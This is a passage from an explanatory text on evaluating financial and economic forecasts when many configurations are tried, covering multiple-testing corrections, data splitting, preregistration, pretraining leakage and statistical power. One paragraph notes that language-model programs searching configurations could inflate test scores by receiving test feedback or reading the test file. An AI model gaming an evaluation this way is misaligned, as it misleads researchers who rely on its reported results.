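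Hansen applied his test to a large number of regression forecasts of annual US inflation, with a random walk as the benchmark, and found the random walk inferior to the regressions. The best regression had the form of a Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment or other measures of slack in the economy. Inflation is much more predictable than daily returns, so a search among inflation models is more likely to find one with real predictive power.

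### Which configurations beat the benchmark?

When the Reality Check or the SPA test rejects its null hypothesis, the researcher can name only the best configuration as better than the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method can identify others. The researcher first calculates the 5% threshold for the largest recentred average across all the configurations, as in the Reality Check. Every configuration whose average exceeds the threshold counts as better than the benchmark, and the researcher removes it from the list. The researcher then recalculates the threshold from the remaining configurations, which can only lower it, and repeats the process until no more configurations exceed it.

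Repeating the steps does not raise the chance of any false positive above 5%. Until the procedure makes its first mistake, all the configurations without an advantage are still on the list, so the threshold is at least as high as it would be for them alone. The best of them exceeds that threshold at most 5% of the time.

This guarantee also holds when some configurations are truly better than the benchmark and others are not. Romano and Wolf call it strong control, and note that White proved only weak control, which covers the case where no configuration is better. A researcher who wants to identify which configurations beat the benchmark needs strong control.

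Romano and Wolf tested 105 hedge funds with complete monthly records from January 1992 to March 2004, using the risk-free interest rate as the benchmark. With raw average returns, the method identified no fund as beating the benchmark. The standard errors differed by a factor of up to 22, so the most volatile funds set the threshold for all of them. With studentized returns, the method identified six funds in the first step and a seventh in the second. None of the seven was among the ten funds with the highest raw averages.

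Requiring a complete record excluded funds that closed before 2004 from the list, which probably helped the survivors. *The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata* describes a ready-made command for the Romano-Wolf method and describes the method as much more powerful than Bonferroni and Holm.

### The model confidence set

Sometimes there is no obvious benchmark, or there are several. For these cases, *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) presents a procedure that compares the models with one another and removes them one at a time.

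1. For each configuration still in the set, calculate how much higher its average loss is than that of the others, and divide by the standard error.
2. Resample whole dates to test whether the largest of these values is compatible with all the configurations being equally accurate.
3. If it is not, remove the configuration with the largest value and return to step 1.
4. When the test no longer rejects, the configurations that remain form the model confidence set.

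At a 95% confidence level, the set contains the best configuration, or all of the best if several tie, at least 95% of the time in large samples. The method controls the probability of leaving out a best configuration, but the set can still contain many worse ones. The *Module Reference* for arch, a Python package that implements it, incorrectly says that the method controls the probability of a worse model being in the set.

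Hansen and colleagues compare the resulting set to a confidence interval. Uninformative data give a large set, just as they give a wide interval, because the test cannot justify removing anything. In one market of the running example, all 48 configurations are equally accurate, and the set contains all of them about 95% of the time. Adding the zero forecast would normally leave most of these useless configurations in the set, because its true advantage of 1% is less than one standard error over 250 days.

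Membership in the 95% model confidence set is therefore weak evidence in a model's favor unless the set is small. Even a small set does not show that its members beat the benchmark if the benchmark was not among the candidates.

### Any false winner, or a small share of them?

Under the familywise error rate, one false winner among 40 counts the same as 40 out of 40. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false winners among the winners a procedure names, with the share set to zero when it names none.

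The usual way to control the false discovery rate, by Benjamini and Hochberg, compares the j-th smallest of K p-values with jα/K. It finds the largest j that passes and declares the j smallest p-values significant. For the four p-values used to illustrate Holm's method, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. All four pass, compared with two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. The standard proof requires p-values that are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.

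White prefers the familywise error rate because the aim is to select the one model that appears best and use it. A low average share of false discoveries does little to protect someone who relies on a single forecast. The false discovery rate is better suited to screening, as in Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann's search through thousands of accounting ratios, where the researcher keeps a large group and can tolerate some false positives.

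When no configuration has any skill, every declared winner is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure and Bonferroni's are both designed to name a winner in at most 5% of such tables.

Easy wins can distort the false discovery rate, though. Suppose the researcher adds 60 cells scored against the previous day's return, a benchmark that even useless configurations beat by almost 50%. With 60 certain winners among 300 cells, the next p-value only has to be below 61 × 0.05/300, or about 0.01, instead of 0.0002 as before. The neural network on feature set F, which has a Clark–West p-value of 0.002 in Market 4, now passes. The list should therefore include only cells that test the same question.

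### Many models that contain the benchmark

When every configuration contains the benchmark as a special case, the Reality Check has the same problem with nested models as the Diebold–Mariano test. Clark and McCracken (2010) point out in *Reality Checks and Comparisons of Nested Predictive Models* that the theory behind White's and Hansen's tests does not cover this case.

White's application is an example, because each of the 3,654 regressions contains the constant-only benchmark. Under the approximation in the section on nested models, estimating three useless coefficients would centre each regression's test statistic at about −0.7 instead of zero. The published p-values were therefore probably too high for a test of whether the indicators contained any information.

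Clark and McCracken replace the resampled dates with artificial outcomes. For forecasts one step ahead, the procedure is as follows.

1. Fit a regression with all the candidate features to the full sample and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. Add the results to the fitted values of the benchmark regression. In this artificial series, the extra features have no predictive value.
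4. Repeat the entire forecasting exercise on the artificial series, with the features at their actual values, and record the largest test statistic.
5. Do this many times and compare the actual maximum with the artificial ones.

Because the researcher re-estimates every model on every artificial series, the threshold accounts for the error added by estimating useless coefficients. Multiplying the residuals also preserves the timing of volatile periods. For longer horizons, an extra step reproduces the autocorrelation that overlapping forecasts create. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, the ordinary bootstrap rejected true null hypotheses far too rarely in most cases, while theirs usually rejected them at close to the intended rate.

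They applied the method to monthly commodity prices, with forecasts from 1997 to 2008. The benchmark used the previous month's price change, and 27 larger models added a futures price, exchange rates or both. The model with the lowest error used the futures price and the Australian dollar. After allowing for the search across models, its p-value was 0.016 with a statistic that divides the gain in MSE by the model's MSE. The SPA test did not reject the null hypothesis that no larger model beats the benchmark.

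Clark and McCracken also compared 13 leading indicators of US economic growth. Four quarters ahead, building permits had a corrected p-value of 0.001 on the same statistic, but the studentized statistics were not significant even at the 10% level. Calculating all the statistics and reporting the most favourable one is another search, so the choice of statistic belongs in the plan. Clark and McCracken's simulations favour the unstudentized versions for nested models, whereas Hansen recommends studentized ones for other comparisons.

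As with the Clark–West test, a significant result does not show that the fitted model forecasts better than the benchmark. The proof that the procedure is valid covers only linear regressions fitted by least squares, not neural networks or random forests. Running it on 240 cells, with 500 artificial series for each, would also take 120,000 complete forecasting exercises.

Clark and McCracken describe a simpler approach by Hubrich and West for a short list of models. The researcher calculates the Clark–West statistic for each model and compares the largest with the simulated maximum of normal variables that have the same correlations as the statistics. The test worked reasonably well for forecasts one step ahead but rejected too often for forecasts four steps ahead.

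### Resampling several markets together

With five markets, the matrix of loss differences has 250 rows and 240 columns. When the researcher draws a date, they must take all 240 entries for that date. If they drew dates separately for each market, a global crash would fall on different days in different markets, and the artificial data would lose the correlation between markets.

Resampling each market separately treats the markets as independent, which understates the standard error of an average over markets. If loss differences have a correlation of 0.6 across markets, a configuration's average R² has a standard error of 1.05%, but separate resampling would give 0.57%. The 5% threshold for the best of 48 averages would then be 1.7% instead of 3.2%. If the 48 configurations were independent of one another and exactly as accurate as the benchmark, the test would produce a false winner about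 90% of the time.

When markets are in different time zones, blocks should be longer than one day so that a fall in New York and the next day's fall in Tokyo usually stay in the same block. The researcher should also either studentize each market's loss differences or divide them by that market's benchmark MSE, because otherwise the most volatile market sets the threshold.

The columns must cover every result that the researcher might report. A researcher who would report the best single cell needs 240 columns, one for each cell, while one who would report the best average needs 48. A researcher who also wants to choose the markets can include an average for every possible group of them. Five markets form 31 groups, so there are 48 × 31 = 1,488 columns. Many of these are nearly the same, and the resampling preserves their correlations, so the threshold rises much less than it would under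 a Bonferroni correction.

### When part of the list is missing

The main objection to all these tests is that they require the full list of configurations, and researchers rarely keep one. Leaving out failed configurations makes the threshold too low. Suppose a researcher tries 48 independent configurations in one market, keeps the eight with the best scores and runs the Reality Check on only those eight. The threshold falls from 3.07 to 2.49 standard errors. If all 48 are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, the false positive rate is 26% instead of 5%.

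White's procedure makes it easy to keep a record of the search from the start. The researcher fixes the resampled dates once, then stores the highest average so far and the highest recentred average in each artificial period. Each new configuration can only raise these numbers or leave them unchanged, so with 500 artificial periods the record needs only 501 numbers. A colleague can continue the search later without knowing which models were already tried, but needs the same data, benchmark and test dates, and the same random seed to recreate the artificial periods.

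If the record of which configurations were tried is lost, a researcher can sometimes rebuild it by running every configuration that the code could have produced. Sullivan, Timmermann and White's 7,846 rules similarly stand in for the rules that traders might have tried over the years. A reconstruction can miss ideas that the researcher dropped after an early look at the data, but it is usually much closer to the full set of trials than the published table is.

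A reader who has only the published p-value can divide 0.05 by it to find the largest number of attempts at which the result would survive a Bonferroni correction. This number is 13 for White's direction forecasts, which have a naive p-value of 0.0036, and two for the neural network in Market 4, which has a Diebold–Mariano p-value of 0.02. Correlation between the attempts would allow somewhat more, but a methods section that lists eight feature sets and six models implies at least 48 attempts.

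## Keeping the search away from the test data

Statistical tests that correct for trying many configurations need a full list of what the researcher tried. The list isn't needed if the researcher makes every choice on earlier data and scores only the chosen configuration on later data, because the later data is then used for only one comparison.

In one market, the best of 48 useless configurations has an expected R² of +1.8% over 250 validation days. On the next 250 days, which are the test days, its expected R² is −1%, the same as for any other useless configuration. The choice depends only on returns up to day 1,000, and luck on those days is unrelated to luck on days 1,001 to 1,250. An ordinary Diebold–Mariano test with a threshold of 1.645 is therefore valid on the test days, however many configurations the researcher tried.

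Keeping the search away from the test data removes selection bias, but it doesn't ensure a good choice. Suppose one of the 48 configurations is the skilled forecaster with an expected R² of +1%, and the other 47 are useless. Selecting on a year of validation data would pick the skilled one about 28% of the time. It would then pass the Diebold–Mariano test in about 20% of test years, so the procedure would find it about 5% of the time. A corrected test on all 500 days, with the threshold of 3.07 for 48 independent configurations, would find it about 2.5% of the time.

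Diebold (2017) discusses work by Hirano and Wright on predictors with weak signals. They found that choosing a model on held-back data often performs poorly in its conventional form but performs well when combined with bagging. In bagging, the researcher repeats the selection and estimation on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts.

### Looking at the test data again

Suppose the chosen configuration scores −1.4% on the test data, and the researcher adds a feature and tries again. The test period is now a second validation period, because the researcher will probably stop when the score looks good. After five independent attempts with useless configurations, the expected best test score is about +0.5%, and after ten, almost +1%. If each forecast were exactly as accurate as the benchmark, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of the five passed a test at the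 5% level.

A researcher can also use the test data without opening the file, for example by choosing gradient boosting because a published paper reported success with it in the same market and years.

Programs that propose and revise configurations on their own, like the language models in Gençay's study, can make far more than 48 attempts. The best of 10,000 independent useless configurations would have an expected validation R² of about +3.9%, but its expected test R² would still be −1%. The search can inflate the test R² too if the program receives the test score after each attempt or can read the test file. Denying the program access to the test data is safer than instructing it not to look. Gogas notes that software can record repeated runs but cannot stop a user from making them.

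### Validation in time order

Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into blocks, called folds, and tests a model on each fold after fitting it to the others. If the researcher assigns days to folds at random, a model may forecast day 600 after training on day 601. For time series, each fold should come after the data used to fit the model. With 1,000 days before the test period, a researcher could use these five folds.

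| Fold | Fit on days | Validate on days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–500 | 501–600 |
| 2 | 1–600 | 601–700 |
| 3 | 1–700 | 701–800 |
| 4 | 1–800 | 801–900 |
| 5 | 1–900 | 901–1,000 |

This gives 500 validation days instead of 250. If the forecasts are equally good in every fold, the chance of picking the one skilled configuration out of 48 rises from 28% to about 50%.

Forecasts several days ahead also require a gap between the rows used for fitting and those used for scoring. Suppose the target is the return over the next five days, and the researcher makes the first test forecast at the end of day 1,000. The target in the training row for day 999 runs to day 1,004, so it is not yet known, and neither are the targets for days 996 to 998. Removing these four rows solves the problem. For a horizon of h days, the gap is h − 1 rows, and each validation fold needs the same gap. Gogas's software can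 leave this gap, but the user has to set it.

### Repeating every step inside each fold

Before fitting a model, researchers often fill missing values, limit outliers, rescale the inputs and discard features that seem irrelevant. Each step uses estimates from the data. If researchers perform these steps once on all the training data, the validation days influence the model they are supposed to test.

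Gogas measured the effect with 80 rows of data and 120 predictors of pure noise. The model had to assign each row to one of two classes and was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. The cross-validated AUC was 0.77 when the software selected predictors once, using all the training rows, and 0.42 when it repeated the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's fitting rows.

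The score is high because the search covered so many predictors. With 80 rows, the correlation between a useless predictor and the outcome has a standard error of about 1/√80, or 0.11. The largest of 120 such correlations, ignoring the sign, should be about 2.8 times that, or 0.31. Selecting predictors on all the rows favors those whose chance correlations extend into the validation rows, so the model appears to forecast those rows.

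An earlier version of Gogas's software had this flaw. It also filled missing values and limited outliers outside the folds, but correcting those two steps changed the validation scores by 0.03 or less, so feature selection was by far the more serious problem. A final test on later data would still have shown that the model was useless. But the researcher could choose a configuration that selects from 120 inputs over a better one that doesn't, because of its inflated validation score.

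### The training window and the first test date

Trying several training-window lengths multiplies the number of configurations. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list the windows used in well-known exchange-rate studies. In the studies with monthly data, the windows range from 93 months in Meese and Rogoff's paper to 216 in another. Researchers can also search over the date on which testing starts. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied this kind of search for regressions with expanding windows.

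Both papers simulated data in which the null hypothesis was true and counted how often the most favourable choice passed a 5% test.

| What the researcher searches | False positives |
|---|---|
| Five training windows | More than 13% |
| Every window from 30 to 170 observations, out of 200 | 17.5% to 25.3% |
| Every start date from 10% to 90% of the way through the data, one extra predictor | 15% |
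| The same dates, five extra predictors | Nearly 22% |

The ranges in the second row cover three kinds of test. The increases are smaller than for independent attempts because neighbouring windows and start dates share most of their data.

Hansen and Timmermann found that false positives are most likely when the test period starts late and is therefore short. Searching only start dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data doubled the false positive rate. A real signal is easier to detect with an early start date, so a significant result that appears only in a short final period is especially suspect.

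They also forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 with data from 1926 to 2010, using the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds as the predictor. The results were often significant at the 5% or 10% level if testing began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. The smallest p-value was 0.034, which rises above 0.10 after allowing for the search over start dates.

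Rossi and Inoue instead take the largest test statistic over all windows, or the average, and compare it with a critical value that allows for the search. In their exchange-rate tests with a single window of 120 months, a model based on interest-rate differences significantly outperformed a random walk for Canada and Italy, and a model of central-bank policy did so for Canada and the United Kingdom. When they searched over windows, they found more evidence of predictability even after the correction, particularly in short windows. This is plausible if the relationships change over time. However, these are tests for nested models, so a significant result does not mean the forecasts have a lower MSE. Rossi and Inoue also did not correct for choosing among countries and models.

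### Do out-of-sample tests guard against a search?

Researchers often assume that testing on later data protects them from finding patterns by accident. Diebold calls this belief "largely false". Two common versions of the full-sample criteria that he recommends multiply the MSE of the fitted model by a penalty:

AIC = e^(2k/T) × MSE

SIC = T^(k/T) × MSE

Here k is the number of estimated coefficients and T the number of observations. With 1,000 days of data, adding ten useless coefficients reduces the training MSE by about 1%. The AIC penalty then raises the score by 2%, leaving it about 1% worse than without the features. The expected MSE on new data is also about 1% worse. The SIC penalty is 7%, so SIC is less likely to select useless features. Both criteria use every observation, and neither requires a start date for testing, which would be another choice to search over.

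Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, made the cost of splitting the data more explicit. A Wald statistic for one coefficient is the squared estimate divided by its estimated variance. For a regression with one extra predictor, expanding windows and constant variance, the total reduction in squared error over the test period, divided by the error variance, is approximately

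W(all data) − W(first training data) + log ρ

where ρ is the share of the data that comes before the test period. If the predictor is useless, each W averages about one and they cancel, leaving log ρ, which is −0.22 when testing begins 80% of the way through. A real effect in the early data raises both W terms, so subtracting the second discards some of the evidence. Diebold concluded that in this setting, splitting the data makes real effects harder to detect and offers no benefit in return.

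In their 2015 reply, Hansen and Timmermann argued that out-of-sample tests are much harder to trick, because useless predictors lower the squared error in the training data but raise it in new data. They simulated regressions with four useless predictors and measured how often the sum of squared errors fell by at least 9.49 times the error variance. A single regression did this 5% of the time in the training data. To reach the same 5% in new data, they had to take the best of 4,845 regressions, one for every choice of four predictors from 20.

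Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that this protection has limits. It exists because estimating useless coefficients increases a larger model's expected forecast error, and the Clark–West adjustment removes that penalty. Searching over start dates weakens the protection further. They recommend also reporting results from the training data, because a model that does well in the test period but fits the training data poorly is more likely to have been lucky.

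The running example has the same kind of protection, but the chance that at least one of the 240 useless cells passes the Diebold–Mariano test is still about 86%. Diebold also acknowledges that full-sample criteria can give misleading results in samples of realistic size, and points to simulation methods such as White's Reality Check.

A forecast is out of sample if the researcher did not use that day's data to fit the model. Out-of-sample forecasts still have selection bias if the researcher used the same days to choose the model.

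### A preregistered study of two index futures

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, data periods and tests before seeing the results. Upadhyay (2026) preregistered *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, a study of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. The main comparison covered five pretrained models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex). Each used the last 400 one-minute observations to forecast the return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes.

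Each model received the data in four forms: prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, and returns measured over equal amounts of trading volume instead of equal lengths of time. Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets give 160 combinations. Upadhyay made the development choices on data from 2023 and 2024. The main test data ran from January 2025 to spring 2026, and Upadhyay opened it about five hours after fixing the main tests on 4 November 2026.

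The benchmark was a forecast of no change. A cell counted as a success only if its absolute error was at least 0.5% below the benchmark's and its 95% interval was entirely below the benchmark's error. The 0.5% minimum prevents a tiny difference from counting as a success just because the sample is large.

None of the 160 cells beat the no-change benchmark. The best had an error 0.7% higher than the benchmark's, and every cell's interval lay entirely in the range where the model does worse than the benchmark. The SPA test, applied to the 60 cells per market with transformed inputs, gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets, because the test statistic is zero, its minimum, when every configuration does worse than the benchmark. In a further check on 39 days from September and October 2026, none of 120 cells succeeded.

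Much of the error came from forecasts that were too large. Upadhyay rescaled the forecasts on the validation data, using the outcomes themselves to choose the scale. The best errors then ranged from 0.35% below the benchmark's to 0.2% above it. Although this method favored the forecasts, no cell reached the required 0.5% reduction.

#### A volatility success with a simple explanation

One registered hypothesis did pass. Moirai 2.0, using returns divided by recent volatility, forecast five-minute volatility better than HAR in both markets. Its loss was 2.9% lower for the Nasdaq contract and 1.9% lower for the S&P contract, on a measure that penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

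But the model's input already included an exponentially weighted average of past squared returns, which Upadhyay used to rescale the data. Used alone as a forecast, that average had a loss 4.5% below HAR's for the Nasdaq contract and 3.2% below it for the S&P contract. Moirai's forecasts were significantly worse than this average in both markets. Preregistration had limited the search, but only the comparison with this extra benchmark showed that the model added nothing to its input.

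In the same study, Kronos, a model trained on financial data, produced daily forecasts whose ranking was significantly related to Nasdaq returns in the main test period. But trading on them earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 from always holding the contract, so the hypothesis failed. In the later data, the relationship disappeared for the Nasdaq, but the S&P result met both the ranking and trading criteria. Upadhyay did not claim this as a discovery, because the S&P was a secondary market and its result was one of four examined after the main test had failed.

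#### What the study could have missed

Upadhyay created artificial data to find out which signals the tests could detect. The data kept the sizes of real one-minute returns but replaced their signs, so that each return had the same sign as the one before with a chosen probability. The table shows the number of runs, out of 11, in which a forecaster passed all three detection criteria.

| Artificial signal | Forecaster who knows the rule | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
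|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes, 70% repeated | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq, 5 minutes, 80% repeated | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P, 5 minutes, 80% repeated | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq, 30 minutes, 80% repeated | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Below about 60% repetition, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed, so the negative result on real data is little evidence against weak signals. The models reduced the absolute error in most five-minute runs with 80% repetition, but often failed the criterion based on squared error. Ridge regression had the advantage of training on data with the same artificial signal. Upadhyay also could not rule out profitable trading, because in 60% of the Nasdaq cells the upper end of the interval for average profit before costs was above the cost of a trade.

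Using absolute error is another limitation for anyone interested in MSE, because it could miss a signal that affects the mean return but not the median, such as one that predicts rare large moves.

Upadhyay also registered the plan only by recording digital fingerprints of it in local logs, with no outside registry, and did not keep earlier versions. Before Upadhyay froze the plan, the software had already printed the average and standard deviation of returns in the test periods. These weaknesses would matter more if the study had reported a narrow success, but it is hard to see how they could have made all 160 cells lose.

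### Models that may have seen the test dates

Even if a researcher keeps the test data separate, a pretrained model may already have been trained on them. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where they included a closely related series. For example, training on the Dow Jones index exposes a model to much of what happened to the S&P 500 on the same dates.

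*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unintentionally tested three models on datasets those models had been pretrained on. It reports that their MSE was "47% - 184% lower" than that of the best models without this exposure. An MSE cannot fall by more than 100%, so the larger figure probably expresses the gap as a percentage of the lower MSE. The comparison is also between different models, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. In another case, a paper tested several models on an electricity dataset that all of them had been trained on.

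Comparing errors before and after a model's training cutoff can reveal memorisation. In Upadhyay's study, Chronos's error on 30-minute Nasdaq returns was 8.6% higher than the benchmark's before the cutoff and 8.4% higher after it, which gives no sign of memorisation. However, a change in the market could hide an advantage from leakage or make one appear to exist. Only data recorded after a model's release are certain to be new to it. Part of Upadhyay's main test period came before some of the models' releases, but the 39-day check came after all the releases.

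### Live benchmarks

A live benchmark collects forecasts before the outcomes exist. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) presents one with 17 datasets from 11 fields, including weather, traffic and cryptocurrency prices. This benchmark scores a model only on forecasting tasks issued after the model joined. Two other live benchmarks from 2026, TS-Arena and Impermanent, each cover a single field.

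Wen and colleagues found that the live rankings differed greatly from those on fixed historical datasets. Leakage in the older benchmarks could be one reason, but so could new conditions, different datasets and chance. Models that join at different times need to be compared on the dates they share. A developer who enters 20 versions and advertises the best one reintroduces selection bias, even though no version could have seen the outcomes.

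For daily returns, the main drawback is the long wait. The skilled forecaster in the running example would need about 2,500 trading days, or ten years, to have an 80% chance of passing a single Diebold–Mariano test. Testing in five independent markets would shorten this to two years, but if the markets' loss differences had a correlation of 0.6, it would take almost seven.

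## How often each rule gives the wrong answer

A strict rule makes researchers less likely to report lucky results but more likely to miss real gains. They can count these errors in simulated data, where they decide whether any forecast has skill, but not in market data, where nobody knows which forecasts do.

### Gogas's simulation

Gogas ran 400 artificial data sets through 4Cast Lab, 100 for each of four designs. Each data set has 300 monthly values of a target and five predictors.

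- **A.** The target is a random walk, and the predictors are slow-moving series unrelated to it.
- **B.** The target is a random walk with drift, and the predictors are unrelated random walks.
- **C.** One predictor's value in the previous month explains 5% of the variance of the target's monthly change.
- **D.** The same, but the predictor explains 30%.

The software fitted ten models to the first 240 months, chose one by cross-validation and kept the last 60 months for testing. The benchmark forecast was the last value. The table shows the percentage of data sets that counted as a success under each rule. Gogas counts every success in A and B as false.

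| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen model has an ordinary R² of at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| Best of ten on the test data beats the last value | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| Chosen model beats the last value, no test | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| Chosen model beats it, Diebold–Mariano p < 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Chosen model, Clark–West p < 0.05 | 7 | 13 | 23 | 85 |
| Reality Check, all ten models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
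| SPA test, all ten models | 1 | 5 | 9 | 43 |

A high R² is almost as common without a signal as with one, because forecasting a random walk by repeating its last value gives an R² of around 90% over 60 months.

Picking the best model on the test data gives a false success in 32% of the random-walk data sets. Most of this risk comes from the lack of a significance test, since a single model chosen beforehand also wins by luck in 21% to 25% of them. In the running example, a useless configuration has a 21.5% chance of winning, so at least one of ten independent ones would win 91% of the time. The 32% rate is much lower, probably because the ten models here share the same inputs and some are too inaccurate to win often.

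Adding the Diebold–Mariano test almost eliminates false successes. Gogas used a two-sided test but counted only wins, so equally accurate forecasts would produce a false success about 2.5% of the time, and estimation error lowers the rate further. But the rule also detects the strong signal in only 36% of data sets and the weak one in 5%. If the signal varied independently from month to month, a forecaster who knew the true relationship would pass in roughly 60% of data sets with the strong signal and 13% with the weak one, so 60 months is too short a test for the weak signal even with a perfect model.

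The Clark–West test detects the strong signal far more often, but it also rejects in 13% of the data sets in design B. Gogas attributes this to the random-walk predictors. With such persistent inputs, the statistic may not be close to normally distributed. The drift may also contribute, because the benchmark repeats the last value and ignores it. A model that estimates the drift therefore has some real information, and a few of these rejections may be correct.

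The Reality Check never rejects, even in design D. This fits its known weakness when some models are very inaccurate. The SPA test, which limits this problem, rejects in 43% of the design D data sets. The Reality Check can still work on real data. On 59 economic and business series, it rejected in 20% of cases for forecasts one month ahead, compared with 47% for the SPA test.

How much to trust a reported success also depends on how common real signals are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 series contain the strong signal and the other 900 are random walks. Picking the best model on the test data would produce 87 true successes and 288 false ones, so fewer than a quarter would be real. The Diebold–Mariano rule would produce 36 true successes and about five false ones. If the 100 signals were weak, that rule would detect only five of them, and about half of its successes would be false. These figures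 are rough because each rate comes from only 100 or 200 data sets.

### A software error exposed by random walks

The simulation also exposed an error in the software's SPA test. When no model beats the benchmark, the test statistic is zero and the p-value should be 1, as in Upadhyay's study of index futures. The software counted only resampled values strictly above the statistic. Many resampled values were also exactly zero, and leaving them out gave a p-value close to 0. The software therefore reported a significant winner in 22% and 32% of the data sets in the two random-walk designs, even though no model had beaten the benchmark in those data sets.

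Gogas had checked the software's p-values against other programs, but only when at least one model beat the benchmark. The table shows the corrected results. Any researcher can run a similar check by feeding random walks through the whole procedure and counting the successes.

### US unemployment and one month in 2020

Gogas then applied the software to the monthly US unemployment rate from January 1948 to September 2025. The test forecasts start in April 2010, so they include the jump from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020. The first four rows give the RMSE in percentage points.

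| | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.824 | 1.375 | 1.711 | 2.000 |
| Model chosen on earlier data | 0.901 | 1.654 | 2.312 | 2.323 |
| Random forest | 0.816 | 1.252 | 1.518 | 1.678 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.835 | 1.230 | 1.469 | 1.614 |
| Diebold–Mariano p-value, chosen model | 0.158 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.350 |
| SPA p-value, ten models | 0.766 | 0.317 | 0.245 | 0.116 |

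Cross-validation chose linear models at every horizon, and their RMSE was 9% to 35% higher than that of the last-value forecast. Even the 35% difference is not significant. One month ahead, the jump in April 2020 alone accounts for about 86% of the last-value forecast's total squared error over 185 months, so the other months add little information to the test.

Someone who compared all ten models on the test data would probably have reported the result for gradient boosting. Its RMSE twelve months ahead is 19% lower than that of the last-value forecast, an out-of-sample R² of 35%. But the SPA test, which accounts for the search across models, gives a p-value of 0.12, and all ten models stay in the 90% model confidence set. The gain may also come from a single episode. A tree model's forecasts normally stay within the range of its training data, where unemployment never exceeded 10.8%. When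 unemployment was 14.8%, the model would therefore have predicted a fall, and unemployment did fall. Gogas treats the result as a hypothesis to test on new data.

### How much data a real gain needs

Gogas's weak signal explains 5% of the variance, which would be far too much for daily returns. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, gives a way to judge what smaller values mean. Suppose a forecaster calls the direction correctly with probability p, whatever the size of the move. The forecast with the lowest MSE is then 2p − 1 times the average absolute return, with the predicted sign, and its expected R² against a forecast of no change is

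R² = κ(2p − 1)²

The constant κ depends on the distribution of returns. It is 0.64 for normal returns, and Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for the S&P 500. Predicting the direction correctly 52% of the time therefore corresponds to an R² of 0.64 × 0.04² = 0.1%, or slightly less for the S&P 500.

The link between directional accuracy and R² depends on the forecaster calling the direction of small and large moves correctly equally often. If returns are normally distributed around a mean that also varies normally, and the forecaster knows that mean, the forecaster is right more often about large moves. An accuracy of 52% then corresponds to an R² of about 0.4%, which is still small.

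The test period needed to detect such a forecast follows from the loss difference. Let the forecast equal the true conditional mean, so that its variance is R² × σ², where σ² is the variance of returns. The loss difference 2rf − f² then has a mean of R² × σ² and a standard deviation of about 2√R² × σ². Dividing the mean by the standard error over n days gives the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic:

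½ √(n × R²)

A one-sided 5% test requires a statistic of 1.645. If the expected value were exactly 1.645, the test would miss the gain half the time, as *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) points out in a similar calculation. An 80% chance of detection, called 80% power, requires another 0.842 standard errors:

n = 4 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / R² ≈ 24.7 / R²

For a true R² of 0.5%, the test needs about 4,900 days of data, or 20 years of trading. A Bonferroni correction for 240 cells raises the threshold from 1.645 to 3.53, which increases the requirement to about 15,300 days, or 61 years.

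| True R² | Direction correct, Zhang's formula | Direction correct, normal forecasts | Years for one test | Years with a correction for 240 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 99 | 306 |
| 0.5% | 54.4% | 52.3% | 20 | 61 |
| 1% | 56.3% | 53.2% | 10 | 31 |
| 2% | 58.9% | 54.5% | 5 | 15 |

A single test on 250 days has 80% power only if the true R² is above 9%, which is not credible for daily returns. With 966 test days, as in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, the true R² would need to be about 2.5%. The paper could not statistically distinguish its neural networks from a last-price forecast and acknowledges that the test lacked power.

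Other kinds of forecast also need many observations to show that an improvement is statistically significant. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecast errors and found that a 20% reduction in MSE typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant. In one example, a model of quarterly changes in the Dow Jones index had an MSE 16% below that of a no-change forecast over 96 quarters, but the p-value was 0.06. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that forecast events, calculates that an edge of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market consensus would take between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to detect with 80% power.

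#### What the 20 years assume

The calculation assumes that the forecast is the right size. If it is 50% too large, the expected statistic halves and the test needs four times as much data, about 80 years. If it is twice the right size, the expected gain is zero and more data does not help.

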